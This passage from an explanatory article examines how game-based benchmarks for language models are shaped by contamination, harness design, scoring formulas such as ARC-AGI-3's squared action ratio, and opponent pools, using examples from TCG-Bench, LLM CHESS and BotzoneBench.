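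Familiarity can cause mistakes too. In one game about farmers, the models applied a rule that a player who acquires a new kind of goods loses the old kind. Common sense would suggest this rule, but the game's description left it out. Deliberately changing rules could therefore be a good way to test whether a model follows the ones it was given. Small changes may not prevent recall, though, since some models wrote "peashooter" in AdvGameBench.

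*Cards Against Contamination* (Alrashed, Wang and Orabona, 2026) keeps part of the game secret instead. Its benchmark, TCG-Bench, is a two-player card game with public general rules and 30 private cards. During the match, a model reads what the cards do, so it can play, but it shouldn't have seen strategies for them in training.

In a test of how much exposure to a game matters, a model with 3 billion parameters raised its win rate from 16% to 30% after training on 2,000 examples of expert play mixed with 8,000 ordinary examples. Some of this gain might come from learning the answer format, since the harness replaces any move it can't read with a random legal one. Training another copy on a different game with the same format would show how much. Some of the gain may also be real skill, which is a problem only if people take the score as a measure of general reasoning.

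Because the cards are private, outsiders can't inspect them. Testing a commercial model also means sending the card descriptions to the company that runs it. If the cards leak, Alrashed and colleagues plan to replace them, and they expect scores to remain comparable over time. But in their own tests against an opponent of the same strength, Qwen3-235B won about 33% of its games with the private cards and 19% with a public set, so a new private set could also shift every score.

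Shadarevian and colleagues use generated betting games that don't depend on secrecy. They rate each game on five kinds of complexity, including how much information is private and how much the best play depends on the opponent. Matching new games to old ones on these ratings could reduce the comparability problem, but probably wouldn't remove it.

### What the harness does to a chess score

Most language models in *LLM CHESS* couldn't reliably beat a player that moves at random, but this result partly reflects how well they could operate the harness. Models without special training in reasoning lost 71.9% of their games by failing to operate it, for example by entering three invalid commands in a row, and only 2.8% by checkmate. Reasoning models lost 24.4% through such failures and were never checkmated.

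The harness gives a model three commands, which show the board, list the legal moves and make a move. The researchers varied this setup for two models at low reasoning effort and ran 30 games against the random player in each condition. In the table, a draw counts as half a win.

| Setup | Grok 3 Mini (%) | o4-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.7 | 73.3 |
| Board and legal moves in the prompt, one command | 71.7 | 96.7 |
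| Board in compact chess notation | 63.3 | 95.0 |
| No list of legal moves | 36.7 | 86.7 |
| Previous moves included | 75.0 | 76.7 |

Depending on the setup, o4-mini leads Grok 3 Mini by 2 to 50 points. Thirty games are too few to interpret small changes, such as Grok's 10-point gain with one command, but o4-mini's 23-point gain from the same change is larger than chance would usually produce.

Removing the list of legal moves hurt Grok's play but apparently not o4-mini's, so no single setup is neutral between models. Testing several setups and reporting the range of results would be more informative and may be worth doing, even though each setup needs a new set of games. In Chinese chess, a prompt ablation suggested that much of an apparent failure to remember the board came from faulty instructions.

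### How ARC-AGI-3 counts actions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions or a stated goal. The ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares, tries actions, and has to work out what the actions do and what completes the level. According to *Schema* (2026), 25 of the games are public and the foundation keeps another 110 private, which limits what models can memorise.

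The score depends on how many actions a model takes compared with people playing for the first time. *VISTA* (2026) gives the formula for each completed level:

level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

Here *a* is the number of actions the model took and *h* is the median number taken by people who completed the level. An unfinished level scores zero. A game's score is a weighted average of its level scores, in which level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. Extra credit for beating the human median can offset slow levels but not unfinished ones.

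Suppose a game has three levels, which people typically complete in 20, 30 and 40 actions. A model completes level 1 in 20 actions and level 2 in 60, but doesn't complete level 3. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0, so its game score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0) / 6, or 25%.

The scoring squares the ratio of human actions to model actions. In an example from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a model that takes 100 actions where a person took 10 scores 1% for the level. A very low score can therefore come from a model that completed many levels slowly. Restarting a level also counts as an action (*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, 2026). Thinking doesn't count, so a model can write thousands of tokens before each action without losing points. Because the score measures only how much a model needs to experiment, computation has to be reported separately.

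### One model, two ARC-AGI-3 scores

Frontier models scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 came out. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% in the official harness. The Decoder reports that this harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a setup that kept the reasoning and summarised older parts of the conversation instead of dropping them. ARC Prize responded that a standard setup makes comparisons between companies fair.

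ARC Prize now publishes results from two harnesses. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for the model at each level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
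|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

With the Provider Adapter, reasoning effort makes almost no difference to Astra's score, whereas the Standard results alone would suggest that Astra needs a lot of reasoning to do well. With reasoning effort set to none (bottom row), there should be little hidden reasoning for the adapter to preserve, but the score still rises by more than 60 points. Much of the improvement may therefore come from keeping a fuller record of the game so far.

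Astra also used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter on the games it solved in both harnesses, perhaps because it didn't have to keep working out the same things. At maximum effort with the adapter, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI used the 99.9% score to declare the era of artificial general intelligence. ARC Prize considers Astra's results a major advance but doesn't claim they amount to general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and goals and are much simpler than the real world.

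The gap has persisted in newer models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a provider adapter. It scored 70.3% in the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026), Mowshowitz gives Claude Fable 5.2's Standard score as 79%. Fable is therefore ahead when both models use the Standard harness, and comparing its 79% with Astra's 100% would mix results from different harnesses.

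The Standard harness makes it easier to study how a model reasons because the notes are readable. In one game, Astra recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each step identifies a mechanism by its colour. Because the model loses its other reasoning, it probably relies on such notes when it acts later. Researchers could check this by altering a note and seeing whether the next actions change. The model scores higher with the Provider Adapter, but that harness preserves reasoning that ARC Prize can't read, so the record of how the model got its score is less complete.

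The visual format of the games also affects how well models do. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five public ARC-AGI-3 games as text puzzles, and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five. The text versions could not reproduce the games' logic exactly, because some of it is spatial, so they may also be easier in other ways.

### Why win rates depend on the pool

Many benchmarks have models play each other and rank them by average win rate. Suppose model A wins 80% of its games against B, B wins 80% against C, and A and C are evenly matched. In a tournament among the three, A averages 65%, B 50% and C 35%.

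Now C's developer enters two more versions of C that play exactly like it. A's average falls to 57.5% and B's rises to 65%. B leads the table, although no model has changed and B still loses to A four times out of five. Elo-style ratings fitted to these results would also rank B above A.

Even a perfect player's win rate depends on the opponent. In PlyBench's version of Nim, whoever moves second can always win, and each model moves second in half of its 100 games against each opponent. Gemini 3.1 Pro won every game against a random player and against Monte Carlo tree search, and 50 against a perfect opponent, the most possible.

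A weaker opponent isn't always easier. In tic-tac-toe, GPT-OSS 120B drew 80 of 100 games against the perfect opponent but only 68 against tree search. The number of games it forfeited with an illegal or unreadable move rose from 8 to 23, while its ordinary losses did not increase. Rada and Lisý suggest that tree search sometimes plays badly and so creates positions that were rare in the model's training data. If so, part of the apparent effect of the opponent is an effect of memory.

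### A fixed ladder of opponents

One remedy is to test every model against the same set of game programs. *BotzoneBench* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) takes its programs from Botzone, an online platform where people enter programs in competitions. It sorts the programs for each of eight games into levels. Level 0 is random play, and the programs at each higher level typically win 70% to 90% of their games against the level below. Where possible, a level includes several programs that work in different ways, so that a model can't advance just by exploiting one program's pattern of play.

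A model starts at level 0 and moves up whenever it wins at least half of its games, not counting draws. Its progress score within a level is twice its win rate, so a model that wins 34% of its games at level 1 stays there with a score of 68%. Tic-tac-toe uses draws instead of wins, because a perfect opponent never loses. A new model needs to play only the programs on the ladder, and its rating doesn't change when other models are added.

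The table shows the level that each of the five largest models reached in four of the games.

| Model | Gomoku | Reversi | Mahjong | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The levels are comparable only within a game, because each game uses different programs as opponents. The levels also depend on which programs are available. In chess, four of the five models got past the random player but won no games at level 1, so the ladder can't distinguish between them. In poker, Gemini beat the strongest available program, so the ladder can't measure how much stronger Gemini might be.

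Promotion also involves luck. With one program per level, a model plays 32 games at each level of a board game. If its true chance of winning each game is 40% and there are no draws, it still has about a one-in-six chance of winning at least half. Small differences in the progress scores are therefore unreliable. The published table also labels these scores as win rates, which can't be right, because GPT-5.2 has 87.5% at a Gomoku level it didn't pass.

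A fixed opponent can also show that all the models in a comparison are weak. In *ChessArena* (2026), 13 models played over 800 games, mostly to compare the models with each other. None of them beat Maia-1100, a program that plays like a human amateur, and some lost to a player that chose moves at random. *LLM CHESS* uses an engine with adjustable strength to rate o3, at low reasoning effort, at 758 on Chess.com's scale, slightly above the site's average player. This rating is more informative than o3's 90% win rate against random moves.

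BotzoneBench lists the legal moves in every prompt, and Li and colleagues report that even the smallest model they tested consistently followed the rules. Many models in *LLM CHESS* had to request that list with a command and failed before finishing a game. Scores against a fixed ladder of opponents are comparable only if the test setup also stays the same.

### Do game scores predict performance elsewhere?

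Scores in *LLM CHESS* have a moderate positive correlation with scores on LiveCodeBench, a set of difficult programming problems. The paper takes this as a sign that its benchmark draws on general reasoning, but the correlation could also arise only because newer and larger models tend to be better at everything. A more useful test would check whether chess scores still predict programming scores among models with similar overall ability.

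Results in one game don't always predict results in another. Gemini 3 Pro Preview led most of BotzoneBench but was behind GPT-5.2 in chess. Rada and Lisý found that models generally handle Nim better than tic-tac-toe, probably because a short calculation gives the best move in Nim. A model that has learned the calculation can play perfectly without being good at considering an opponent's replies.

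A model's results in a game can also differ from its results on other tasks because of the harness. OpenAI was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores on ARC-AGI-3 because the model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture. Changing two settings tripled the score, so the harness was partly responsible for the low result.

Training a model on a game can weaken any link between its score in that game and its general ability. *ChessArena* reports that Qwen3-8B, after training on chess, played almost as well as much larger reasoning models. Anyone who used game scores to estimate general ability might overrate it, along with the small model that practised TCG-Bench. To find out whether such training transfers, researchers could train a model on one game and test it on unrelated tasks before and after. They would also need to train a second copy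 for equally long on something else, since any extra training might improve the results.
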